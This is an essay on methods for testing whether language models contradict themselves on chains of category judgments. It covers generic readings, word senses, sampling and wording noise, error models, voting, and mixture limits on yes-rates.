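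Either kind of change can break a chain. A seahorse is a fish in the zoological sense, and fish is a food in the culinary sense, but few people would call a seahorse food. All three answers are reasonable, but "fish" changes meaning between the first and the second.

The same applies to language models. If a model answers yes, yes, no about car seats a thousand times in a row, sampling noise is not a plausible explanation, but the model may still be coherently answering a question the tester did not mean to ask. Hampton's results show that people commonly read category questions generically, so a tester has to rule out that reading before calling a stable broken chain a contradiction, even though the results do not show that models read the questions this way.

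### Asking about every chair

Studies of people suggest that asking whether every chair is furniture helps less than one would expect. Uceda-Sosa and colleagues already included "every" as one of the four wordings in their tests.

Jönsson and Hampton gave students pairs of sentences such as "All sofas have backrests" and "All uncomfortable handmade sofas have backrests". Anyone who accepts the first has to accept the second, as long as uncomfortable handmade sofas are sofas. A separate group of students accepted 90% of statements like "All uncomfortable handmade sofas are sofas". When students judged both sentences of a pair in one booklet, with others in between, they rejected the narrower sentence in 27% of the cases where they had accepted the broader one. In another experiment, where the two sentences appeared one above the other, students did this in 17% of such cases.

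They also tried stronger wording, with different students judging the two versions of each sentence. With either "all" or "every single", students accepted the narrower sentences about 15 percentage points less often than the broader ones. With either "100% of" or "all … always", the gap was about 10 points, but the experiment was too small to show whether the two gaps really differed.

Leslie, Khemlani and Glucksberg (2011), in *Do all ducks lay eggs?*, found that people accept some plainly false universal statements. Their participants agreed 51% of the time with statements like "all ducks lay eggs", although male ducks don't. Some of them may have taken "all ducks" to mean all kinds of duck, or only the females. Leslie and colleagues therefore told another group how many ducks there are in the world, to direct attention to individual birds. That group still agreed 30% of the time. The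 effect was confined to traits that stem from the nature of the kind. The first group accepted statements like "all cars have radios" only 13% of the time.

These sentences are about properties rather than is-a links, but they have the same logical form as a chain, so a yes to "Is every chair furniture?" does not prove that the respondent considered every chair. But because the question says "every", a person who answers yes and also says that a car seat is a chair but not furniture has contradicted himself, provided the words kept their meanings. This is still a contradiction even if a habit of thinking about typical chairs explains it.

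The choice of quantifier may also matter. Katsos and Stockall distinguish "all", "all the" and "each" by how sensitive they are to context, so it is safer to use one of them throughout a test than to switch between them.

### Testing the car seat

A test that separates these explanations needs three controls. First, the tester asks each question in its plain form and with "every", and asks directly about exceptions. Second, the tester repeats the questions with a definition that fixes the sense of each term. Third, the tester compares borderline members with clear ones. The tester asks the model each question many times, in separate calls.

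For the car seat, the tester might define a chair as any one-person seat with a back. The table shows the answers to expect under each of three explanations of the broken chain.

| Question | Generic reading | Shifting sense of "chair" | Stable incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a car seat a chair? | yes | yes | yes |
| Is a chair furniture? | yes | yes | yes |
| Is a car seat furniture? | no | no | no |
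| Is every chair furniture, without exception? | no | yes | yes |
| With "chair" defined: is every chair furniture, without exception? | no | no | yes |
| With "chair" defined: can something be a chair but not furniture? | yes | yes | no |

The first three rows are the same in every column, so the plain questions cannot distinguish the explanations. The fourth row identifies the generic reader, which no longer accepts the claim about chairs when it must cover all of them. A model with a shifting sense may still answer yes here, because it interprets "chairs" as household chairs, but its answer should change when the definition includes car seats. The last row guards against a model that interprets "every" as loosely as many people do, since such a model might answer yes in the fifth row and still agree that there are exceptions.

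The tester must also repeat the first and third questions with the definition in place. If the model now answers that a car seat is not a chair, or that a car seat is furniture, the chain is no longer broken. "Furniture" needs a definition too, because of the gap in Hampton's test. No definition should mention car seats, since the model could then copy the answer from the prompt. Even a careful definition has a drawback, because it shifts the test towards how well the model applies a stated meaning and away from the meaning it would use unprompted.

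For comparison, the tester can replace the car seat with a kitchen chair and an armchair. If similarity to a prototype is the cause, a model that denies that car seats are furniture should still accept that kitchen chairs and armchairs are. Its acceptance of deck-chairs and ski lifts as furniture should fall in between.

### Testing humans and animals

A model may also say that a human is a mammal and a mammal is an animal, but that a human is not an animal. The word "every" is less useful here because "every mammal is an animal" is a well-known fact of biology, and a model will probably affirm it whatever it says about humans.

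The sense of the word matters more. In zoology humans are animals, but in everyday English "animal" often means a creature other than a human, as in "no animals allowed". The tester can ask the same questions under each definition:

| Question | "Animal" means any member of the animal kingdom | "Animal" means any such creature except humans |
|---|---|---|
| Is every human a mammal? | yes | yes |
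| Is every mammal an animal? | yes | no |
| Is every human an animal? | yes | no |

Neither column contains a broken chain. If the model's answers follow the definition in each case, the original broken chain probably came from mixing the two senses. The second definition states the answer, so it only tests whether the model can follow a definition. The first tests for contradiction, because a model contradicts itself if it accepts that definition and affirms that every human is a mammal and every mammal is an animal, but denies that humans are animals.

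Vagueness is a weaker excuse for a broken chain in biological categories than in furniture. Hampton had students give a reason whenever they called an item's membership intermediate. For biological categories and sciences, 49% of the reasons were that they did not know enough, compared with 8% for sports, tools and furniture. People seem to assume that biological questions have a right answer even when they do not know it.

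### What would count against the generic reading

The generic reading of "chairs are furniture" allows exceptions. That reading is hard to defend if, with the word senses fixed, a model's answers repeatedly include the claims that every chair is furniture, that nothing could be a chair without being furniture, and that a car seat is a chair but not furniture.

Clear members provide a harder test. A dog is a very typical animal, so similarity to a prototype gives a model no reason to deny that a dog is an animal. If the chain of dog, mammal and animal stays broken under the zoological definition, the generic reading does not explain the break. The generic reading also does not explain why a model would break the chain as often for kitchen chairs as for car seats.

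## Repeated questions and random error

Even when every term has a fixed meaning, a chain of taxonomic judgments may be inconsistent only because of random sampling. Repeating the questions can help test for this, but answers vary for several reasons, and each kind of repetition reveals only some of them.

### What changes between askings

Repeating an identical prompt reveals sampling noise, but not how much the answers vary with the prompt's wording. Rephrasing a prompt can change the answer even when the meaning stays the same, and so can reordering its words, for example from "Answer yes or no" to "Answer no or yes".

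In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of repeating a question and rewording it. They gave four models 402 questions from three benchmarks, each in seven equivalent wordings, and drew five answers per wording at temperature 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers differed in correctness more often when the wording changed than when it stayed the same. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Qwen3 8B's answers differed in correctness in 6.6% of repeated samples and 17.2% of rewordings.

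A benchmark's original wording can also be unrepresentative. For the median model, the result under the original wording differed from the result under most wordings on 15.3% of TruthfulQA questions. A tester who uses one wording per is-a question could therefore get a result that most other wordings would not give.

The models in the resampling comparison were well behind the current frontier. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found that harmless changes to the prompt account for up to half of the variance in a model's correctness. Under the worst type of paraphrase, Claude Opus 4.5 lost only 0.4 points of accuracy on average, while GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost 5.7. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, and they acknowledge that some of the variance attributed to prompt changes may therefore be sampling noise.

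*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) uses rephrased yes-or-no questions about linked lists, which are closer to the is-a format. Strong models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, answered nearly all yes or nearly all no. Weaker models, such as Llama 3.1, gave answers that were closer to an even split.

How much variance comes from sampling and how much from the prompt depends on the task, so an error rate for is-a questions has to be measured on is-a questions. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 11% of the variance in originality to sampling and 36% to the prompt, but for fluency it attributes 34% to sampling and 4% to the prompt. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), the prompt typically accounts for 1% to 20% of the variance in how often a model prefers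 one item to another.

### Option order

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 open models on multiple-choice questions, rotating the options so that each appeared once in every position. Its "flip rate" is the share of questions on which a model's choice changes. Less accurate models had much higher flip rates, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and flip rate. The flips occurred mainly on questions where the two leading options were close in probability.

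Repeating a question with the options in the same order does not reveal a model's preference for an option's position. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) gives an example from Laya, a small model that chooses between labelled options. On one question, Laya chose option A with probability 0.83 when A was "poor people" and 0.84 when A was "rich people". A tester who asked a thousand times in one order could get a clear majority for one answer, but the other order would give an equally clear majority for the opposite answer.

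Order may matter less for familiar is-a questions. According to *Bits or permutations?* (2026), Tamba studied four commercial models and could detect position bias only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, the models made too few errors to show it. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking models to think step by step reduced the bias in almost all of those tested.

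### Why greedy decoding does not settle the answer

Greedy decoding removes the random choice of words, but its repeatable answers can hide how undecided a model is. Suppose that under one wording the yes-rates for the three questions of a chain are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.45. Greedy decoding gives yes, yes, no every time, which is a contradiction. If another wording raises the last yes-rate to 0.55, greedy decoding gives yes, yes, yes every time, which is consistent. Two testers using different wordings would therefore report opposite results, whereas repeated sampling would show both that the model is nearly undecided on the last question.

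Faghih and colleagues found that, with greedy decoding, repeated runs of the same wording disagreed in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, while different wordings disagreed in up to 16.4%.

Repeated greedy runs can disagree, though in theory they never should, because computers round numbers and the result of a sum therefore depends on the order of the additions. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A server processes several users' prompts together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of its additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that hosted models vary even at temperature zero and, in a passage that Willison quotes, attributes this mainly to changes in server load, which change the batch size. The differences are tiny, but *How Much Determinism Can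 Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they can change the greedy choice when the two highest scores are almost equal.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much the probabilities in four open models changed from run to run. Those between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 barely moved. So a model that is almost certain that dogs are animals should give that answer nearly the same probability each time.

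Long answers are more prone to random variation, because one changed word can alter everything after it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition under greedy decoding varied across 12 hardware settings, with a standard deviation of up to 9%. Using more precise 32-bit arithmetic almost eliminated the variation.

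Whoever runs the server can remove this variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a serving mode that removes it but runs about 34% slower on average. Because this mode also accepts a random seed with each request, a tester needs to change the seed each time a question is repeated. Otherwise the same prompt and seed would return the same answer, and the model would look perfectly consistent. For a test based on repeated sampling, numerical variation is mostly harmless, since it adds a little noise that averages out with the rest.

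### True answers and random errors

Psychologists who study preferences have a similar problem. A person who chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A may really have circular preferences, or may have made one error. Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, separates these cases with a model that assumes each person has a true pattern of answers. Responses match that pattern except for random errors, which are independent of one another and occur less than half the time. By asking each question twice in a session, a researcher can estimate the error rates, and from them how common each true pattern is.

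For an is-a chain, let $e$ be the probability that a response departs from the model's true answer. "True" here refers to what the model would answer without random error, whether or not that answer is correct. If the true pattern is yes, yes, yes, the chain looks broken when only the third response is an error:

$$P(\text{looks broken} \mid \text{yes, yes, yes}) = (1-e)^2\,e$$

If the true pattern is yes, yes, no, the chain looks broken when there are no errors:

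$$P(\text{looks broken} \mid \text{yes, yes, no}) = (1-e)^3$$

If the errors are independent, squaring these probabilities gives the probability that the chain looks broken in both of two runs. The table uses an error rate of 0.1.

| True pattern | Looks broken in one run | Looks broken in both of two runs |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 8.1% | 0.66% |
| yes, yes, no | 72.9% | 53.1% |

Counting a chain as broken only if it breaks in both runs eliminates more than 90% of the false alarms, but it also misses almost half of the truly broken chains. Chains whose true pattern is yes-no-no or no-yes-no are also one error away from looking broken, so they cause false alarms at the same rate as yes-yes-yes chains. The remaining patterns need at least two errors to look broken, which happens less than 1% of the time.

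### How many breaks are real

Suppose a tester asks 1,000 chains twice and 40 of them break both times. Let $s$ be the number of stably broken chains, and assume that the true pattern of the others is yes, yes, yes. Then

$$0.5314\,s + 0.0066\,(1000 - s) = 40$$

which gives an $s$ of about 64. The model also gives the number of breaks to expect in any single run.

| Chains | Number | Broken in a single run | Broken in both runs |
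|---|---|---|---|
| Stably broken | 64 | 46 | 34 |
| Coherent | 936 | 76 | 6 |
| Total | 1,000 | 122 | 40 |

A single run shows about 122 broken chains, nearly twice the true number. About 76 of these breaks are noise, and the run also misses more than a quarter of the chains that really are broken. Of the 40 chains that broke twice, about six broke only because of noise. The probability that a particular chain's break is stable is about 38% after one broken run, 85% after two out of two and 98% after three out of three.

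The estimate of 64 is uncertain. If the 1,000 chains are a random sample from a larger set, chance alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 41 to 87, even if the tester knows the error rate exactly. If many of the coherent chains have true patterns further from a break, there are fewer false alarms and the estimate rises, to at most 75.

The error rate itself comes from disagreement between runs. Two responses to the same question differ when exactly one of them is an error, so the share of disagreements $D$ is

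$$D = 2e(1-e), \qquad e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - 2D}}{2}$$

An error rate of 0.1 corresponds to 18% disagreement. The tester needs a good estimate of $D$ but does not need to know the correct answers. With the same 40 double breaks, an error rate of 0.05 would imply 52 stably broken chains, and 0.15 would imply 77.

For Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA, the formula gives an error rate of about 3.4% from repeated samples and 9.5% from different wordings. At those rates, a coherent chain would look broken in 3.2% and 7.8% of single runs, respectively. TruthfulQA's questions are not is-a questions, but the gap shows how much a tester who resamples only one wording could underestimate the noise.

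### Testing the assumptions

The worked example uses one error rate for all questions, although some questions are harder than others. Suppose the error rates for the three questions are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.26. The average is still 0.1, but a coherent chain now looks broken 25% of the time in one run. It looks broken in both runs 6.2% of the time, more than nine times the earlier figure. Birnbaum's model allows a separate error rate for each question, and a test of is-a chains should do the same.

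Separate error rates for the three positions may still not be enough, because difficulty also varies from chain to chain. Suppose the model always answers yes to both links in all 1,000 chains, but in 160 of them its answer to the third question is a coin toss. No chain is stably broken, yet about 40 will break in both runs. The answers to the third question will disagree in about 80 chains, which implies an error rate of 4.2%, and the error model will then give an estimate of about 42 stably broken chains. A third run would reveal the mistake. If 42 chains were stably broken, about 37 would break in all three runs, but the coin tosses would produce only about 20.

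Errors may also be more common in one direction. In *Dominance and transitivity*, a study of 220 people who judged each problem four times, Birnbaum used two error rates per problem and estimated about 3% true violations of transitivity. A language model that leans towards "no" would also need two rates, because it would slip from "yes" to "no" more often than from "no" to "yes".

Independence between errors is harder to ensure. If the cause of an error in the first run is still present in the second, the second run repeats the error. If every error repeats, a coherent chain looks broken in both runs 8.1% of the time, compared with 0.66% if errors are independent. The runs never disagree, so the estimated error rate is zero, and every false alarm looks like a stable contradiction. Repeated greedy runs come close to this case. Different wordings can too, if they share an instruction that makes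 "no" more likely or a word that the model misreads each time.

Statistical tests can sometimes detect that errors are not independent. Birnbaum constructs two sets of responses in which errors cluster, and the true-and-error model fails a chi-square test on both. Birnbaum and Quan, in *Note on Birnbaum and Wan (2020)*, simulated data from 57 models, some with dependent errors, and found the analysis robust to certain violations. But no statistical test can detect an error that every wording shares equally. Control questions can help here, because an instruction that pushes the language model towards "no" should also make it deny obvious links unrelated to the chain.

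### Three yes-rates

Birnbaum's method assumes that people keep the same true preferences throughout a session, so the combinations of answers within a session are evidence of those preferences. He gives several invented data sets in which each question gets a particular answer 60% of the time. In one, nearly all the true patterns are circular, and in another none are. Only the combinations of answers within sessions distinguish these two data sets.

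When a language model answers each question in a separate call, its answer to one doesn't affect its answers to the others, so the tester could shuffle each question's answers between runs without losing any information. A thousand runs of a three-question chain with a fixed prompt therefore yield only three yes-rates, $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$. The expected share of broken runs, in which the model answers yes to the first two questions and no to the third, is $q_1 q_2 (1 - q_3)$.

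For that one chain, the model's "true" answer to each question is the more common one, and the error rate is the share of answers that differ from it. These quantities fit any three yes-rates perfectly, so the error model cannot be tested on these data. Yes-rates of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 would count as a truly broken chain, even though only 21.6% of the runs would show yes, yes, no. Such rates could also come from a mixture of coherent taxonomies.

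Varying the wording restores some of the missing structure. If the tester asks all three questions in one phrasing and then all three in another, each phrasing serves as one of Birnbaum's sessions.

### How many times to ask

Let the yes-rates under different wordings have variance $\sigma_w^2$, and let a single answer have an average sampling variance of $\sigma_s^2$. With $W$ wordings and $n$ answers to each, the variance of the estimated overall yes-rate is

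$$\frac{\sigma_w^2}{W} + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{Wn}$$

If a question has a yes-rate of 1 under half of the possible wordings and 0.6 under the other half, then $\sigma_w^2$ is 0.04 and $\sigma_s^2$ is 0.12. Forty answers to one randomly chosen wording give a standard error of 0.21. Five answers to each of eight wordings reduce it to 0.09, and one answer to each of forty wordings reduces it to 0.06. The last design gives the most precise average, but it cannot separate wording variation from sampling noise. Eight wordings with five answers each is a reasonable compromise.

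*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends at least three paraphrases, repeated sampling and a change of option order. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures sampling noise with ten random seeds on one prompt, and wording variation with 30 versions of the prompt at temperature zero. For yes-or-no questions, temperature zero would hide any wording effect that does not move the yes-rate across one half, so sampling at a nonzero temperature is better for both measurements.

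*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that more prompts and repetitions reduce random error but not the effect of the chosen temperature, model or scoring method. Testers have to vary those choices or report how much the results depend on them.

A two-stage design reduces the number of calls. In the first stage, the tester asks each of the 1,000 chains three times in separate calls, with a new wording each time, which takes 9,000 calls. With an error rate of 0.1 and 64 stably broken chains, about 272 chains will break at least once, including 62 of the 64. The tester could follow up only the roughly 70 chains that break at least twice, but would miss nearly a fifth of the stably broken ones.

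In the second stage, the tester asks each question from the 272 chains five times in every combination of eight new wordings and two answer orders. This gives 80 answers per question and takes about 65,000 calls in total. The wordings are new because the first stage selected these chains for having broken under the old ones.

Studies of individual people repeat each question a similar number of times. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, presented each choice 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. *Individual true and error model getting the most out of limited data* notes that existing methods need a lot of data to reach adequate statistical power.

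Estimating an average over many questions takes far fewer repeats of each question. Faghih and colleagues found that asking half of a benchmark's questions in two wordings each, which takes as many queries as one ordinary run, usually estimated a model's average success about as precisely as its accuracy. That would be enough to compare two models, though not to decide whether a particular chain is stably broken.

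### When majority voting helps

If errors are independent and occur at a rate of 0.1, the majority of five answers is wrong 0.86% of the time. If the tester takes this majority vote on each question, a coherent chain looks broken 0.84% of the time and a truly broken one looks broken 97% of the time. This is far better than requiring a break in both of two runs, but it takes 15 calls per chain instead of six.

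Voting amplifies whichever answer is more common. If the correct answer is yes but the yes-rate is 0.4, a single answer is right 40% of the time, a majority of five 32% and a majority of 25 only 15%. In this case, adding votes makes the model more consistent but less accurate. Even a large vote is unreliable when the yes-rate is near one half. At a yes-rate of 0.45, the majority of 101 answers is still yes about 16% of the time. A tester should therefore report the yes-rate alongside the winning answer.

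Ok and colleagues saw this effect when they combined answers from different option orders. Their method presents the options in one order and in reverse, multiplies each option's two probabilities and picks the option with the highest product. It made the models' choices more stable and raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. But the share of questions on which a model chose the same wrong option in every order rose by 6.2 points. In nine out of ten of these new cases, the wrong option had already been the model's most frequent choice.

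Voting can also turn an intermittent break in a chain into a permanent one, for example if a bias shared by all the wordings lowers the yes-rate for "Is a poodle an animal?" to 0.3. Voting over samples from a single prompt is riskier still, because it removes only sampling noise, not any effect of that prompt's wording or option order.

### Error standards in a test of moral values

A November 2026 study of moral preferences, rather than taxonomy, shows how much a verdict on transitivity can depend on the error standard. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of wrongs, such as a boy setting traps for stray cats and a woman spraying graffiti on a courthouse, and asked which was worse. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all with reasoning turned off.

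The wrongs violated seven moral principles, including loyalty, fairness and care for others' physical well-being, which form 21 pairs. Wasson and colleagues used six sets of scenarios and presented every pair in both orders. Across the five models, that gave 60 sets of 21 choices. The researchers read the probability of each choice from the first token of the answer, so they did not need to sample.

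A set met the lenient standard if some ranking of the seven principles agreed with every choice at a probability of at least 1/2. The strict standard required at least 9/10. Of the 60 sets, 36 met the lenient standard and only eight, six of them from GPT-5.2, met the strict one. DeepSeek met the lenient standard in nine of its 12 sets and the strict standard in none, so its choices often followed a ranking, but only weakly. Thirteen sets met a third standard, which allows a mixture of rankings.

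Seven principles form 35 triples, and one circular triple is enough to fail a set, so neither result gives the violation rate for single triples. But only 0.24% of the possible patterns of 21 pairwise choices are transitive, so 36 passes out of 60 is far more than random choices would produce.

Reversing the order in which the wrongs were presented changed the ranking or the violations in 26 of 30 comparisons. In eight of the 30, it changed whether the set met the lenient standard.

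Averaging hid this instability. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over its 12 sets, four of the five models met the lenient standard, and their rankings were nearly identical. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from individual sets.

Averaging can also create a violation. Wasson and colleagues give an example that works equally well as the yes-rates of an is-a chain under two wordings:

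| | Is X a Y? | Is Y a Z? | Is X a Z? | Majority pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | yes, yes, yes |
| Wording 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | no, yes, no |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.45 | yes, yes, no |

The chain is unbroken under each wording and broken on average. A tester should therefore look at each wording separately before pooling the answers.

The moral results are little guide to how often models break is-a chains. Moral preferences have no answer key, whereas the transitivity of an is-a chain follows from the meaning of inclusion once the terms are fixed. The two standards still apply to these chains. Under the strict one, a chain is stably broken only if the yes-rates of the first two questions are at least 0.9 and that of the third is at most 0.1. If the model's probabilities are unavailable, a tester needs at least 29 yes answers in a row to one prompt to show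 with 95% confidence that the yes-rate is above 0.9, because a rate of exactly 0.9 would produce such a run slightly less than 5% of the time.

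## Several coherent taxonomies in one model

Suppose that 60% of a model's answers use "animal" in the zoological sense and 40% in the everyday sense, which leaves humans out. Its answer to "Is every human a mammal?" is then always yes, while its answers to "Is every mammal an animal?" and "Is every human an animal?" are each yes 60% of the time. A tester who asks each question once, in separate calls, will get the inconsistent answers yes, yes and no 24% of the time (1 × 0.6 × 0.4), although the taxonomy behind each sense is coherent.

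This hypothesis describes the model's answers using a mixture of coherent taxonomies, but does not require the model to store several taxonomies. It limits the possible yes-rates even when the mixture includes many taxonomies, so it cannot explain every pattern of answers.

### The limit for one chain

Count a yes as 1 and a no as 0, add the answers to the first two questions and subtract the answer to the third. The broken pattern (yes, yes, no) scores 2. Each of the other seven patterns scores 1 or less, so a coherent taxonomy never scores more than 1. A model's yes-rates are weighted averages over the taxonomies in the mixture, and an average of scores that are all 1 or less cannot exceed 1 either:

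$$q_1 + q_2 - q_3 \le 1$$

Here $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ are the yes-rates for "Is X a Y?", "Is Y a Z?" and "Is X a Z?" The limit holds for any number of taxonomies with any weights, whether or not the three answers in a run come from the same taxonomy.

For a single chain there is no other limit, except that each rate must lie between 0 and 1. For example, 100 equally weighted taxonomies can produce yes-rates of 0.6 for the link from X to Y, 0.6 for the link from Y to Z and 0.2 for the link from X to Z. The first 60 contain the link from X to Y, and the last 60 contain the link from Y to Z. Only the middle 20 contain both, so they must also place X under Z. Of the other 80, 40 contain only the link from X to Y and 40 contain only the link from Y to Z, so all 100 taxonomies are coherent.

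The same construction works for any three rates that meet the limit. The overlap between the first two groups is $q_1 + q_2 - 1$, or zero if that is negative, and the limit ensures that $q_3$ is large enough to cover it. Any remaining yeses to the third question can go to any of the other taxonomies without breaking a chain.

### Three examples

Psychologists who study preferences use two other conditions on such rates. When the first two rates are both at least 1/2, weak stochastic transitivity requires the third to be at least 1/2 as well, and strong stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least as high as the larger of the first two.

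| Yes-rates | $q_1 + q_2 - q_3$ | Mixture limit | Weak condition | Strong condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 | 1.0 | met | violated | violated |
| 0.8, 0.9, 0.4 | 1.3 | violated | violated | violated |
| 1, 1, 0.5 | 1.5 | violated | met | violated |

In the first row, the majority answers are yes, yes, no, so a tester who reports only majorities will report a broken chain, even though the 100 taxonomies above produce exactly these rates. In *Transitivity of preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober likewise argue that a violation of the weak condition in people's choices does not imply that anyone's preferences are intransitive. They found that many data sets from experiments designed to elicit intransitive choices were consistent with a mixture of transitive rankings.

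No mixture of coherent taxonomies can produce the rates in the second row. The amount by which the score exceeds 1 gives the smallest share of the mixture that must consist of broken chains, here 30%. The tester needs enough answers to distinguish this excess from sampling noise. With $n$ independent answers to each question, the standard error of the score is $0.7/\sqrt{n}$. At 25 answers per question, the standard error is 0.14, and the score is just over two standard errors above the limit of 1.

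The third row also rules out the mixture, but only if every answer faithfully follows some taxonomy. A model with one coherent taxonomy would have the same rates if it always answered the first two questions correctly and tossed a coin on the third. That behavior is the independent-error model with a very high error rate on one question.

Random errors do not usually cause this problem. If the true pattern is yes, yes, yes and the error rates for the three questions are $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$, the score is

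$$(1-e_1) + (1-e_2) - (1-e_3) = 1 - e_1 - e_2 + e_3$$

This exceeds 1 only if the third question's error rate is greater than the other two combined. With error rates of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.26, for example, the score is 1.22. A similar rule holds for the other coherent patterns. As long as each error rate is below 1/2, errors can push a coherent taxonomy over the limit only if one question's error rate is greater than the other two combined. A tester who finds a score above 1 should therefore check whether the answers to one question are much less stable than the answers to the other two.

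Errors can also hide a contradiction. If the true answers are yes, yes and no, and each has error rate $e$, the score is $2 - 3e$, which meets the limit once $e$ reaches 1/3.

### Why larger taxonomies need more limits

In a larger taxonomy, every chain has to meet the limit, but that is no longer enough. Consider seven links:

- a poodle is a dog
- a dog is a pet
- a pet is an animal
- an animal is a living thing
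- a mammal is an animal
- a canine is a mammal
- a dog is a canine

If the model's yes-rate is 0.5 for each of these and 0 for every other pair, including "Is a poodle a pet?", then every chain scores 1 or less and so passes.

However, no mixture of coherent taxonomies can produce these rates. The seven links form a ring, with the last leading back to the first, and any two neighbours make a chain. A coherent taxonomy that contained both neighbours would also have to contain a third link, such as "a poodle is a pet", but the model's yes-rate for every such link is zero. Any four of the seven links include two neighbours, so each taxonomy in the mixture can contain at most three. The average yes-rate for the seven could therefore be no higher than 3/7, or about 0.43, but it is 0.5.

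Checking chains one at a time can therefore miss an inconsistency spread across a whole taxonomy. When the set of questions is small, a program can list every coherent taxonomy and search for weights on those taxonomies that reproduce the observed rates.

### Degrees of belief

The same inequality applies to degrees of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) presents a theorem that the philosopher Ernest Adams made central to his logic of probability and that Patrick Suppes had proved in 1966. Define the uncertainty of a statement as 1 minus its probability. In a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. For a chain this means

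$$1 - q_3 \le (1 - q_1) + (1 - q_2)$$

which rearranges to the limit on the yes-rates.

A person could be 70% sure that X is a Y, 70% sure that Y is a Z and only 40% sure that X is a Z. These beliefs are coherent if the person gives a 40% chance to both links being true, 30% to only the first and 30% to only the second. But if the person has to answer yes or no, picking the likelier answer each time turns these coherent beliefs into inconsistent answers (yes, yes, no).

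Small uncertainties add up over longer chains. If ten categories form a chain and each of the nine links has a probability of 0.9, the probability that the first category falls under the last can be as low as 0.1. The lottery paradox has the same structure. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, it is reasonable to believe that any given ticket will lose, but not that all of them will. Adams and Levine note that the paradox depends on having many premises, because a few small uncertainties cannot add up to a large one.

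A tester can exclude this explanation by counting only clear answers. If "yes" means a rate above two-thirds and "no" a rate below one-third, every broken chain scores above the limit of 1. Under the stricter cut-offs of 0.9 and 0.1, a broken chain scores at least 1.7.

Temperature complicates the comparison with beliefs, because the yes-rate for a one-word answer equals the model's probability of "yes" only at temperature 1. Rates of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4 at that temperature score exactly 1, but at temperature 0.5 the same probabilities would produce rates of about 0.84, 0.84 and 0.31, which score 1.38 and change the verdict. A tester who wants to treat yes-rates as degrees of belief should sample at temperature 1 or read the probabilities directly, though even then the probability of "yes" may be a poor measure of belief.

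### Llama models choosing between gambles

A short search found no study that applied the mixture limit to a language model's is-a judgments. The closest evidence is about preferences, where the equivalent question is whether a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on choices between two gambles, such as a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 and an 8/24 chance of winning $4.75. The gambles came in five sets of five, most of them from a 1969 study by the psychologist Amos Tversky. Each pair was presented in both orders, in six formats and with ten random seeds, for a total of 60,000 choices. The models made each choice in a separate call, with a one-token answer.

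For each language model, gamble set and format, Song and colleagues tested weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture of transitive rankings. They compared each with an unconstrained model that allowed any choice probabilities. The comparison used a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under the transitive model divided by their probability under the unconstrained one. They counted values above 3.16 as substantial evidence for transitivity, values below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it, and anything in between as inconclusive.

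The Bayes factor here is order-constrained, because the transitive models consist of inequalities between probabilities. If every set of probabilities is equally likely at the outset, the Bayes factor has a simple form:

$$\text{Bayes factor} = \frac{\text{share of probability inside the limits after seeing the data}}{\text{share inside the limits before}}$$

A model that excludes more possibilities can therefore have a higher Bayes factor when the data fit it. With five gambles, about 12% of all sets of choice probabilities meet the weak condition and 5% meet the mixture limits, so the maximum Bayes factors are about 8 and 20, respectively.

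Of the 600 Bayes factors, only 11 gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten of them against the mixture and one against the weak condition. All 11 came from chat or instruction-tuned models, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of the 11 came from the format that combined percentages with dollar signs. The mixture usually had a higher Bayes factor than the weak condition, though its higher maximum possible Bayes factor gave it an advantage.

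The absence of violations in the base models is weaker evidence of coherence than it appears, because Song and colleagues pooled the choices from both orders of each pair. A model that always chose the first gamble would have a rate of 0.5 for every pair and satisfy both conditions. Position bias could therefore look like transitivity, and the published counts do not show how often it did.

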